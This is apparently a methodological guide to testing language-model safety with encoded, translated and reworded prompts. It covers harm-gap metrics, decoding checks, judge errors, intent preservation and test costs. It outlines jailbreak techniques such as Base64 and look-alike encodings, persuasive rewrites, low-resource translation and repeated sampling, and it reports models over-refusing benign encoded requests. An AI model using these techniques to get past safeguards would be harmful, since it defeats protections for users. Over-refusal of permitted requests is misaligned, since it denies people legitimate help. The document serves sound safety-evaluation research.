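A defender needs to know why the target refused. Only a target that recognised the harm has a safeguard that works on encoded text. If the target couldn't read the encoding, the protection may disappear when a more capable model replaces it, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that stronger models decode ciphers that weaker ones can't. A target that refuses prompts because they are encoded also turns away legitimate users, such as a programmer who pastes in a Base64 string from an error log.

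Two harmless checks help separate the explanations. The tester encodes the tree request, asks the target to write out the decoded text, and then separately asks the target to answer the request.

| Why the target refused the harmful prompt | Can it write out the encoded tree request? | Does it answer the encoded tree request? |
|---|---|---|
| It recognised the harm | Yes | Yes |
| It could not read the text | No | No |
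| It refuses anything in that form | Yes, unless it refuses this task too | No |

The exception in the last row does happen. *Base64Bench*, a 2025 test of how well models encode and decode harmless strings, left out three Claude models because they refused the task or set off output filters too often. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that a model can't decode, so the tester should record it as unresolved.

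### When the target can't read the text

In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) counted failures to understand separately from refusals. Maddula sent 300 harmful requests to five small open models, in plain text and in six altered forms. A judge model sorted the replies into harmful compliance, safe responses, comprehension failures and replies too garbled to classify.

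Harmful replies fell from 22.9 per cent in plain text to 0.1 per cent in Base64, but 65.6 per cent of the Base64 replies were comprehension failures, so the fall does not by itself show a large gain in safety. Across the five models, 343 of the plain-text replies were harmful. When Maddula sent the requests that had drawn those replies to the same models in Base64, 299 of the new replies were comprehension failures and only 34 were safe responses.

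Mistral 7B complied with 91 per cent of the plain requests and none of the Base64 ones. It often wrote that it had decoded the text, then answered a different question. For example, it responded to a request for help attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce.

The figure of 65.6 per cent may be too high. A human annotator checked 29 replies labelled as comprehension failures among the most heavily altered prompts and agreed with 19 of the labels, but considered six of the replies safe responses. Gemma 2 9B gave safe responses to 83 per cent of the Base64 prompts. It may have read them and recognised the harm, or refused them because they were in Base64. The study had no benign prompts to help distinguish these explanations, and its judging rules count a short refusal as safe whether or not the model understood the request.

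Some testing tools don't even distinguish a model that refuses an encoded prompt from one that can't decode it. In garak, the description of a passing result on an encoding test is "Response does not decode the encoded payload", so a model that can't read Base64 passes.

### Adding benign prompts

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues added the missing benign prompts. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones. Each harmful request had a benign counterpart on the same topic, so a model that treated the two differently was probably responding to the harm rather than the topic.

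The models received every request in three conditions:

- **Plain:** the request alone, in ordinary English.
- **Template only:** the same request, still in ordinary English, inside a template announcing that it is encoded.
- **Encoded:** the template again, with Cyrillic look-alikes in place of up to 21 Latin letters.

The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on matched benign ones. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92 of the 100 harmful requests and 10 of the 100 benign ones, a gap of 82 percentage points. With look-alike characters, it refused 99 of each, so the gap was zero and the model no longer treated harmful and benign requests differently.

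| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: benign refused | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: benign refused | Encoded: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

A test with only harmful prompts would show refusal rates of 91 to 99 per cent, and all four models would look safe. Llama would rank slightly above Qwen, although Qwen still answered most of the benign requests and Llama answered almost none. Mistral would seem to have become much safer because its refusals of harmful requests rose from 38 to 91 per cent, but its refusals of benign requests also rose, from 1 to 63 per cent.

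The fall in the gap was statistically clear for Llama, Qwen and Tülu. Mistral's gap fell by 9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −6 to 24, so the fall could be due to chance.

The gap can also mislead if a tester reports it without the two refusal rates. Mistral's gaps of 37 and 28 points are fairly close, but it failed to refuse most harmful requests in plain text and refused most benign ones in encoded form. A gap of zero can come from a model that refuses everything or one that refuses nothing.

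When a model refuses text full of look-alike characters, a tester needs to know whether it refuses all such text or has detected harm. This is true even if blanket refusal is the right policy, as some people may think because few honest users send such text. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether models should refuse it.

Few studies check whether models also refuse harmless encoded prompts. Wei and colleagues included only one harmless prompt in their 2023 study. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform prompts and found that only Handa and colleagues (2025) reported how often a model wrongly flagged harmless encoded requests. The highest rate Handa and colleagues reported was 40 per cent.

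### Is the template or the encoding responsible?

An encoded prompt differs from a plain one in having altered characters and a template that announces them. The template-only condition changes only the template. The drop in the harm gap from plain to template-only is therefore the template's effect, and the further drop from template-only to encoded is the effect of altering the characters.

Zhang and colleagues tested all three conditions together in a separate set of runs, so some figures differ slightly from those above. The last two columns give the loss in percentage points, and a negative number means the gap grew.

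| Model | Gap: plain | Gap: template only | Gap: encoded | Loss from template | Loss from characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 80 | 55 | 2 | 25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 48 | 27 | −12 | 21 |

Most of Llama's loss came from the template. Putting it around readable English raised Llama's refusals of benign requests from 10 to 83 per cent. The template hardly affected Qwen, which refused 11 per cent of benign requests without it and 12 per cent with it. Qwen's loss came from the altered characters. For Tülu, the template clearly had an effect, but the 9-point effect of the altered characters could be due to chance. For Mistral, the altered characters clearly had an effect, but the template's effect could be due to chance.

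The answer differs between models because they have learned to refuse different features of a prompt, but the study doesn't establish how they learned this. The four models have different original developers, training data and training methods. The template-only prompt also describes ordinary English as encoded, and some of Llama's refusals may be a reaction to that mismatch.

A different template might produce a different refusal rate with the same encoding, so a tester who concluded from this result that Llama refuses look-alike characters would be largely wrong.

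Tests of content filters need the same controls. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on the same 200 requests in 19 encodings. The template had little effect on either filter. When the encoding added stacked accent marks to the letters, WildGuard blocked 25 of the 100 harmful requests. But it also blocked 45 of the 100 benign requests in plain text, so the 25 blocks do not by themselves show partial success. Altered text can also cause more false alarms. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that, in a Russian-language test, a filter wrongly flagged 13.9 per cent of transformed benign requests, compared with 1.6 per cent of ordinary ones.

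### Checking that the target can decode the text

A harm gap of zero can also mean that the target can't read either set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues found this with mathematical bold letters, which Unicode stores as separate characters from ordinary letters. Mistral could not decode any of them and refused every request, harmful or benign. That made its gap zero, the same as Llama's with Cyrillic look-alikes, although Llama could read most of the look-alike text. Because Mistral could not read the bold text, the researchers did not report a harm gap for it.

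None of the four models could read Base64, so their refusals of it showed nothing about whether they recognised harm. The ability to read Base64 depends partly on a model's size. In *Base64Bench*, models with about 8 billion parameters could barely do the task, while many larger ones did well. In a control test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models each recovered at least 86 of 87 Base64 messages. Inability to read is therefore unlikely to explain why a current large model refuses ordinary Base64, though it could still explain the refusal of a harder cipher.

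A decoding check asks the target to write out only the decoded text, and a program compares the reply with the original. Requiring an exact match is too strict. When Zhang and colleagues began to allow small slips, 328 results changed from "could not decode" to "decoded". Comparing only characters can pass a wrong answer, because "tell me how to cut up a tart" shares most of its characters with the tree request. *Unread or Unenforced?* accepts an inexact answer only if it is close in spelling and contains enough of the important words.

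The check should cover the benign prompts as well as the harmful ones. If a model could decode fewer of the benign prompts, it might refuse more of them for that reason alone, which would shrink the harm gap. Zhang and colleagues compared the decoding rates for the two sets in 16 combinations of model and encoding. The rates were within 2 percentage points of each other in 15 of them. In the other, Tülu with look-alike characters, the model decoded 78 per cent of the benign prompts and 88 per cent of the harmful ones.

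A failed check could also result from an error in the converter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ruled this out for Base64 in *Blind, Not Weak* by decoding all 120 stored prompts with a program. Each decoded prompt matched its original request, so the decoding rate of zero was due to the target.

### How judges misread replies to encoded prompts

Targets often respond to an encoded prompt by repeating it. This response neither refuses the request nor helps with it, but a judge with only two labels must assign one.

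Zhang and colleagues told their judge, GPT-5 mini, to count echoes and irrelevant replies as refusals. To test this, they gave it 1,500 "replies" containing only encoded text, and it labelled every one a refusal. SORRY-Bench similarly counts nonsense replies as refusals. Under such a rule, a target that can't read a cipher and repeats the encoded text gets a high refusal rate.

*Blind, Not Weak* explains that without the rule, a judge may count a harmful request repeated in the reply as harmful help. This error makes the target look more dangerous. The judge may also mistake a repeated benign question for an answer, which makes the target look less likely to refuse harmless requests.

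How echoes are counted can change the result greatly. When invisible characters were placed between the letters, Tülu 3 echoed most of the prompts. Its harm gap was 46 points with the judge's original labels, 69 without the echoes, 17 if every echo counted as a refusal, and 24 if none did. Zhang and colleagues recalculated each gap without echoes and kept the original figure only if the change was smaller than the gap's margin of error, so they rejected results like this one. The look-alike results passed this check for all four models.

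A judge that looks for successful attacks can also mistake ordinary answers for them. Zhang and colleagues tried one that marked 61 to 70 per cent of the replies to plain benign prompts as successful attacks. It was mostly detecting whether the model had answered, so they published refusal rates instead of attack success rates.

### A second encoding gave different results

Of the seven encodings that Zhang and colleagues screened, only look-alike characters and mathematical bold were both readable and largely free of echo problems on more than one model. These are the results for bold on the three models that could read it:

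| Model | Harmful refused | Benign refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 9% | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 41% | 18 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 44% | 6% | 38 |

Llama's harm gap was 18 points here and zero with look-alikes, while Qwen's gap of 77 points was almost as large as in plain text. The gap disappeared completely for only one combination of model and encoding, so it would be too broad to claim that encoding destroys it.

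The refusal rates on harmful prompts also differ widely in this table, from 44 to 86 per cent. A test with only harmful prompts could therefore separate these models, but it would rank Llama above Tülu, the reverse of their order by harm gap. Neither ranking is complete, because Tülu failed to refuse more than half of the harmful requests and Llama refused many harmless ones.

### Progress that a harmful-only test would miss

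Zhang and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 that its developers had released from three successive stages of safety and instruction training. Between the first version and the last, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 with look-alike characters. Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of benign requests. Because both gaps grew by about the same amount, the gap with look-alike characters remained about 34 points smaller.

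Over the same training, the refusal rate for encoded harmful requests fell from 99 to 94 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. A test that used only harmful requests would have shown no improvement, or a slight decline.

All of these results come from small models, and the main comparison uses only one encoding. Large models may behave differently, particularly because they can read more encodings. Zhang and colleagues also chose their encodings and thresholds using the same 200 prompts they reported results on, so it would be valuable to repeat the study with new prompts.

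### Controls to add to a test

A tester can reproduce this design by sending harmful and matched benign prompts in all three conditions. Each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Harmful and benign, both plain | Whether the target normally distinguishes them |
| Harmful and benign, both encoded | Whether it still does so after encoding |
| Plain and template only | How much the template changes refusals |
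| Template only and encoded | How much the altered characters change them |
| Decoded text and original, for both sets | Whether the target could read the prompts |

The benign prompts should cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, because a target could distinguish general questions about cooking or travel from the harmful set by topic alone. Reworded prompts need benign controls as well.

The judge should have separate labels for refusal, compliance, echo, and an unrelated or unreadable reply. A person should read a sample of replies with each label, especially the apparent refusals. If the decoding check fails, the report should call the encoding unreadable for that target and leave it out of the harm gap. If nobody ran the check, the report should list the result as unmeasured rather than as a failure to decode.

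The sample also has to be large enough. With n prompts in each set and refusal rates r₁ and r₂, the approximate 95 per cent margin of error for the harm gap is

±1.96 × √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n + r₂(1 − r₂)/n)

For Qwen's encoded result, with rates of 91 and 30 per cent and n = 100, the margin of error is about 11 points either side of the 61-point difference. The margin can reach 14 points when both rates are near 50 per cent, and halving it takes four times as many prompts.

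## Does the rewritten prompt still ask for the same thing?

A tester can't use decoding to check whether a paraphrase still makes the same request as the seed prompt. Unless a person or a model compares the two prompts, the tester can't tell how to interpret the target's answer, because a full answer to a changed request may be harmless.

### A softened request about a drug

An older PyRIT guide from Microsoft applies the "softener" template to a seed prompt that names an illegal drug and asks how to make it. The helper model returned a question about the general steps in producing "a special chemical compound that is often associated with complex processes".

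A target can't tell from the new question which compound the user had in mind. Aspirin and nylon both fit the description. A target that explains how a factory makes aspirin has answered the question without helping with what the seed prompt asked for.

An attack loop could narrow the question down in later messages, but here the vague question is the entire test.

### Four ways a rewrite can change the request

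The table uses the tree request to show four kinds of change.

| Change | Possible rewrite of "tell me how to cut down a tree" | What happened to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Softening | "What should I think about before having a tree removed?" | It became milder and no longer asks for instructions |
| Abstraction | "How do people remove large plants?" | A general term replaced a specific one |
| Changed task | "Correct the grammar of 'tell me how to cut down a tree'." | The words survive, but the target has a different job |
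| Added content | "Tell me how to cut down a tree at night without the neighbours noticing." | The rewrite asks for something extra |

One rewrite can combine several of these. Microsoft's example softens the request by asking only for "general steps" and makes it more abstract by replacing the drug with a compound.

Counting lost details is a poor way to judge whether a rewritten prompt still asks for the same thing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses three levels of rewriting. The mildest keeps every entity, event and action, the next may drop one of them, and the last may drop any number. On that scale, the drug question is only slightly changed because it drops one entity and keeps the act of making something, even though the lost entity is what made the request harmful.

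Automatic checks can miss rewrites that soften the original. *VEILED-SH* (2026) describes a dataset on self-harm for which three models rewrote forum posts as prompts. After automated quality checks, two of the researchers reviewed 270 of the rewrites and estimated that 10.1 per cent failed to preserve the severity of the original, with a 95 per cent interval of 6.3 to 14.4. The two agreed only weakly on this question (Cohen's kappa of 0.315, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so severity is hard for people to judge too. *HarmTransform* (2025) reports rewrites so indirect that human annotators could not distinguish them from harmless text.

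A rewrite can change the task but keep the sensitive words, which makes the change easy to miss. The quality rules in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) reject any rewrite whose final task has become something like sentiment analysis, grammar correction or a risk assessment of the dangerous content.

The target model can also misinterpret a sound prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into four less widely used languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the replies back into English. Of 50 replies they reviewed from one small model, Vicuna 7B, 31 only gave the request in English. The researchers think the model probably treated the prompt as a translation task. However, a model that repeated the request in Zulu would have produced much the same result, because the program translated every reply.

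Added content can change the test result in either direction. The PyRIT converter that turned a history question into a malicious one also demanded a step-by-step process and recommended tools, and presented the speaker as an "expert adversary". A target might refuse because of that phrase, or give a more detailed answer because of the demand for steps.

Fixed rules can also remove meaning from a prompt, as the first-letter converter does, but a tester can usually predict the loss from the rule. When a helper model rewrites the prompts, the tester needs to check each rewrite.

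### Judging the answer against the seed prompt

Only a judge that sees the seed prompt can recognise that an explanation of aspirin manufacture gives no help with the drug. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define success accordingly. If P is the seed prompt, τ(P) the changed version, L the target and J the judge, an attack succeeds when

J(L(τ(P)); P) = 1

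The target receives τ(P), but the judge compares its reply with P.

A harmful reply shows that an attack succeeded only if it also answers the request. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request about physical assault that drew a harmful answer about assault on the internet. Judging methods that mainly check for harm count this as a success, although the answer doesn't help with the request. Checking by hand, the researchers found that widely used methods based on GPT-4 overestimated the attack success rate by an average of 27 per cent. Fox's shopping assistant, which recommended a navigation device in reply to a question about weapons, raises the same problem.

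A judge given only the reply can mistake a refusal for a successful attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. One judge, OpenAI's moderation classifier, scored each reply without the request. It flagged 34 replies from Llama 3 that a human annotator had not counted as successes, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

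It is also safer to show the judge the seed prompt than the rewrite, because a persuasive rewrite might influence the judge as well as the target. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) added pressure to harmful requests but left the added text out of the judge's input.

Even with the seed prompt, a judge can't settle every case. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an obviously absurd story about pirates, which roughly followed the instruction but was unlikely to deceive anyone. Wan and colleagues recommend that testers state whether success means following the instruction, producing something that could cause harm, or both. The eight judges gave identical sets of replies success rates ranging from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, partly because they disagreed about what counts as success in such cases.

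### How lost meaning changes the success rate

Suppose a helper model rewrites 100 harmful seed prompts, and a judge compares each reply with the rewritten prompt. The judge counts 30 replies as compliance, so the tester reports an attack success rate of 30 per cent.

A reviewer then compares the rewrites with the seed prompts and finds that only 80 preserve the intent. The tested model complied with 18 of those, a success rate of 22.5 per cent. The other 12 successes came from the 20 rewrites that asked for something else.

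Judging the answers against the seed prompt is not enough to correct the figure, even if none of those 12 answers happened to help with the original request.

| Method | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each reply against the rewritten prompt | 30/100 | 30% |
| Judge each reply against the seed prompt and keep all the rewrites | 18/100 | 18% |
| Judge against the seed prompt and remove rewrites that lost the intent | 18/80 | 22.5% |

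The 18 per cent figure counts requests that the target never received as requests it resisted, as does a rate that includes undetected helper refusals. A tester therefore needs to check both the prompt and the reply. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes both checks in its definition of success by multiplying two scores, each 0 or 1, so an attempt counts as a success only if the changed prompt preserves the original intent and the reply fulfils it.

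In general, if a share p of the rewrites preserves the intent, the target complies with a share v of those, and the judge counts a share u of replies to the changed requests as compliance, then

reported rate = p × v + (1 − p) × u

Here that is 0.8 × 0.225 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.30. The reported rate is too high when u is greater than v and too low when u is smaller than v. The first case is likely when a judge scores answers against the softened questions.

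The corrected rate covers only 80 seed prompts, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 15 to 33 per cent. As with prompts lost to helper refusals, the 20 missing results make the rate for the full set uncertain, and it could be anywhere from 18 to 38 per cent. The intent check can also make mistakes. If it wrongly passed five of the changed rewrites, and the judge counted the answers to three of them, the rate would be 21/85, or 24.7 per cent.

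### Measuring intent preservation

Researchers use four main methods to check whether a rewrite still makes the same request.

| Method | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a program measures how closely the lists match | Small edits that reverse or weaken the request |
| Two-way entailment | A model checks whether each text follows from the other | Valid rewrites that are longer or add a reason |
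| A judge's verdict | A person or model compares the two texts and answers yes or no | Changes in severity, unless the instructions ask about them |
| Picking the original from a list | A model sees the rewrite and chooses the matching seed prompt | Changes that stay within the same topic |

Embedding similarity is common and takes little compute. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, used it to test "intent retention" when they built a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, and required a similarity of at least 0.60. For two embeddings a and b, which are lists of numbers, the usual measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

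This score depends heavily on wording. "Tell me how not to cut down a tree" shares eight of nine distinct words with the tree request. "Can you explain the steps to fell a tree?" shares only three of 14, although it means the same thing. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a working system's check on rewritten instructions, which raised an alarm only if the cosine similarity fell below 0.60. The check missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.96. Changing quantities or replacing "must" with "should" produced some of the hardest edits to detect.

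Some other embedding models did better when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared similar amounts of wording. However, the test sets were small, and no single cut-off worked well across the comparisons. Based on these results, a fixed cut-off is still a weak safeguard for test prompts, where "how to make" and "how to prevent" may differ by only one word.

Entailment is closer to what testers need. *Propaganda AI* (2025) treats two texts as equivalent only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Prompts are usually questions or commands, so a tester would first turn them into statements such as "the user wants to know how to cut down a tree". If entailment fails in only one direction, that direction can help identify the problem. When a rewrite adds a detail such as "at night", it entails the seed prompt, but the seed prompt doesn't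 entail it. When a rewrite is more abstract, the seed prompt entails the rewrite, but not the reverse.

The same strictness causes trouble with persuasive rewrites. A rewrite that says arborists blame most accidents on poor technique, then repeats the tree request word for word, fails the two-way test because the seed prompt makes no claim about accidents. The models that judge entailment are also sensitive to length. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) gave such models pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence, and the average similarity was 0.29. An ordinary embedding model made the opposite error, giving 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other. Those tests used answers, so the scores for prompts may differ. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a project that filtered rewritten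 replies with two-way entailment and added a human check.

A judge can consider the purpose of a request as well as its words, but its verdict depends on what it is asked to decide. *HarmTransform* defines preservation as a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the harmful intent survives. The drug question might pass if the judge interprets intent loosely. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses more criteria, checking whether related prompts match in their underlying task, area of harm, type of task and level of detail.

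People may agree that intent survived and still disagree about severity. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), two annotators looked at 100 sets of three prompts, each set expressing one request at three levels of explicitness. They judged that the intent survived in 97 and 100 of the sets, but their rankings by explicitness matched the intended order in only 38 and 33 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that a model used as a safety judge can also reverse its verdict when only the presentation changes.

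A tester can ask a model to pick the original request from a list instead of asking it yes or no whether the rewritten prompt still makes the same request. The tester knows the right answer in advance and can score the model's choice. Kim, Na and Choi (2025), in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, embedded 22 harmful requests in 20 templates, making 440 prompts, and asked GPT-4o which of the 22 requests each prompt contained. It was right 86.59 per cent of the time, compared with about 4.5 per cent for random guessing.

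That accuracy depends on the other items in the list. The 22 requests came from 11 categories of harm, two from each, so the model could often find the right one by topic alone. If the drug request were the only one about chemistry, the model would probably still match the "special chemical compound" question to it, even though the question no longer has the same purpose. A harder list would include near misses, such as a milder version of the seed prompt, a more general one and a question about prevention.

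### The same 370 requests in five wordings

In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a study that checked intent and compared several wordings of the same requests. They took 370 harmful requests from two public sets, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing, and prepared each in five forms:

- the original English
- a paraphrase made by translating it into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back
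- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with some noun phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question written by a language model, DeepSeek-V3

The researchers prepared all 1,850 prompts in advance and sent the same text to five models at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies against the original requests. On a sample of 185 replies, its labels for unsafe compliance agreed closely with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.86). Agreement was nearly as close for Chinese and mixed text as for English.

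Claude also judged that 91.9 per cent of the paraphrases, 93.8 per cent of the translations and 94.1 per cent of the mixed-language prompts preserved the intent. For the indirect questions, the only form written by a language model, it was 82.4 per cent. By Claude's judgment, about 65 of the 370 indirect questions had lost the intent, compared with 22 to 30 prompts in each of the other forms. Zhou and colleagues found that the helper sometimes turned a request into an abstract question.

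The next table gives the percentage of requests that led to unsafe compliance. The last column counts a request if any of its five wordings did.

| Target | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
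| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

No wording was consistently the most dangerous. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, only six showed a statistically clear difference. Five were reductions, and one, for Chinese on GPT-4o mini, was an increase. Many comparisons had too few changed results to detect a modest effect, so the other 14 don't show that wording made no difference.

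If a request counts as a failure when any of its five wordings draws an unsafe answer, the failure rate is 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than with the worst single wording, depending on the model. The gap was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its worst wording was the original, which drew unsafe answers to 55 requests. The other four had lower rates but together exposed 48 more, for a total of 103. Some gap was almost inevitable because the combined total includes every failure from the worst wording, so the useful result is the size of the gap.

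Random variation in the replies doesn't appear to explain the extra failures. When the researchers sent the original prompts to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times each, no request that had been safe became unsafe. According to Claude's labels, changes in intent don't explain the failures either. Counting only the rewrites that preserved the intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's total from 27.8 to 25.9 per cent and didn't change the totals for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.

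Lost intent explains part of the indirect questions' low success rate, but probably not all of it. If DeepSeek-V3 had complied with 18.9 per cent of the indirect questions that kept their original intent, as it did with the original prompts, and with none of the others, its overall rate would have been about 15.6 per cent. The actual rate was 6.8 per cent. In this test, DeepSeek-V3 was responding to rewrites it had written itself.

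Zhou and colleagues then calculated how many of the failures a test with fewer wordings would have found. On average, one wording chosen at random exposed 53 per cent of the requests that failed in at least one of the five wordings. Two exposed 73 per cent, three 85 per cent and four 93 per cent. For a single wording, the figure ranged from 37 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The percentages are based only on failures found with these five wordings, and a sixth might have revealed more.

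Rewording also made the models refuse some harmless requests that they had otherwise answered. The researchers put 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a public test of excessive refusal, through the same process. For 6 to 18 per cent of these prompts, the models answered the original but refused at least one reworded version. By comparison, 5.4 to 13.0 per cent of harmful requests went from a safe reply to an unsafe one. The models may therefore be inconsistent in general rather than particularly weak on safety. The comparison is rough because the harmless prompts were not matched to the harmful ones by topic.

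The study included no ciphers or other encodings, so it doesn't compare model-driven rewrites with the rules that most testing tools offer. The targets are one or two generations old. Three of the four new forms used the same translation service, which may have made their results more alike, and a limit of 256 tokens per reply may have cut off some answers before they became harmful. The one indirect form also can't represent every rewrite by a language model. For example, a persuasive rewrite that repeats the request word for word would probably preserve the intent more than 82.4 per cent of the time.

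The main limit of the intent figures is that the same judge, Claude, assessed both intent and compliance. If Claude wrongly approved a vague rewrite, it may also have wrongly counted the vague answer as compliance. Counting only the rewrites it approved would not remove such errors. The human check covered refusal and compliance but not intent, and Zhou and colleagues describe the 82.4 per cent figure as approximate.

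### Why earlier success rates were higher

These rates are far below some earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating requests into less widely used languages succeeded about 79 per cent of the time on GPT-4. They attribute the difference to newer models handling translated requests more safely, and to earlier attack studies often not checking whether the changed prompt kept the harmful intent.

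The method of judging can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested their translation attacks on three small models and scored the replies in three ways. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0 per cent of the attacks as successful because it treated any reply without such a phrase as compliance. A classifier trained on people's preferences between answers counted 62.7 per cent. A Qwen3 model, which rated whether each reply was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was, counted only 2.7 per cent. The researchers had not checked the Qwen3 ratings against human labels, so 2.7 per cent may not be exact. But the 31 replies that just gave the request in English explain why the phrase search did so badly.

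Extra attempts also raise the success rate. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published attack used that many replies per request and was reported to beat a method that used only one. They also sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83 per cent of the requests drew at least one reply that the judge counted as successful. If rewritten requests reach the same 83 per cent in 50 attempts, the rewriting may therefore have added nothing.

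Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful in the first place. One asked about the subscription model of adult websites. A rewrite can preserve the intent of such a prompt and still reveal nothing about safety, so testers need to check the seed prompts too.

Some success rates remain high under stricter methods. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, trying five techniques on each request for the persuasive rewrites. These rewrites had the highest average success rate according to the Qwen3 judge, at 52.7 per cent. Persuasion was also the most effective change in SORRY-Bench. Zhou and colleagues found that no wording was consistently the most dangerous, but they tested only translations, paraphrases and indirect questions, not persuasion.

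## What does each kind cost, and can the test be repeated?

Suppose a tester applies five rule-based transforms to each of 200 seed prompts, producing 1,000 prompts. The transforms need no model calls, but each resulting prompt needs one call to the target and one to the judge, so the test takes 2,000 model calls.

With five model-driven rewrites instead, the helper model makes 1,000 calls to write the prompts and another 100 if one in ten needs a retry. Checking whether each rewrite kept the intent of its seed prompt takes another 1,000 calls. Including the 2,000 target and judge calls, the total is 4,100 calls.

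In general, S seed prompts, C converters and V versions per converter give N = S × C × V prompts. If a share r of the rewrites needs one retry, then

rule-based calls = 2N

model-driven calls = N(1 + r) + N + 2N = N(4 + r)

Asking the helper for four versions of each rewrite raises the total to 16,400 calls. Asking for 20, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did in their past-tense study, raises it to 82,000. A fixed rule with no random choices produces only one version, so its total stays at 2,000.

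Each extra version tends to reveal less than the one before, as Zhou and colleagues found with their five wordings. With 200 seeds and one converter, each extra version still takes 820 calls.

Persistent refusals also raise the cost. If 100 of the 1,000 rewrites fail on all ten of PyRIT's default attempts and the rest succeed on the first, the helper makes 1,900 calls and produces only 900 prompts.

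The count of 2,000 calls is a little low for fixed rules because it leaves out the decoding check. Asking the target to decode each prompt adds 1,000 calls, for a total of 3,000. The check needs no judge calls, since a program can compare the texts. Adding matched benign prompts doubles the count for both kinds.

### What the calls cost

OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced model, and $0.10 and $0.50 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 22 September 2026). According to Stegmüller's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, the newer GPT-6.2 Sol kept the Sol price in November.

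The table applies those prices to the example. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters or three-quarters of an English word, so the assumed 100-token prompt is about 75 words long. The output figures for the helper, the intent check and the judge include some reasoning tokens.

| Call | Number | Assumed input tokens | Assumed output tokens | Cost at Sol prices | Cost at Luna prices |
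|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | $5.20 | $0.26 |
| Judge | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | $4.00 | $0.20 |
| **Rule-based total** | 2,000 | | | **$9.20** | **$0.46** |
| Helper | 1,100 | 500 | 300 | $4.40 | $0.22 |
| Intent check | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | $3.00 | $0.15 |
| **Model-driven total** | 4,100 | | | **$16.60** | **$0.83** |

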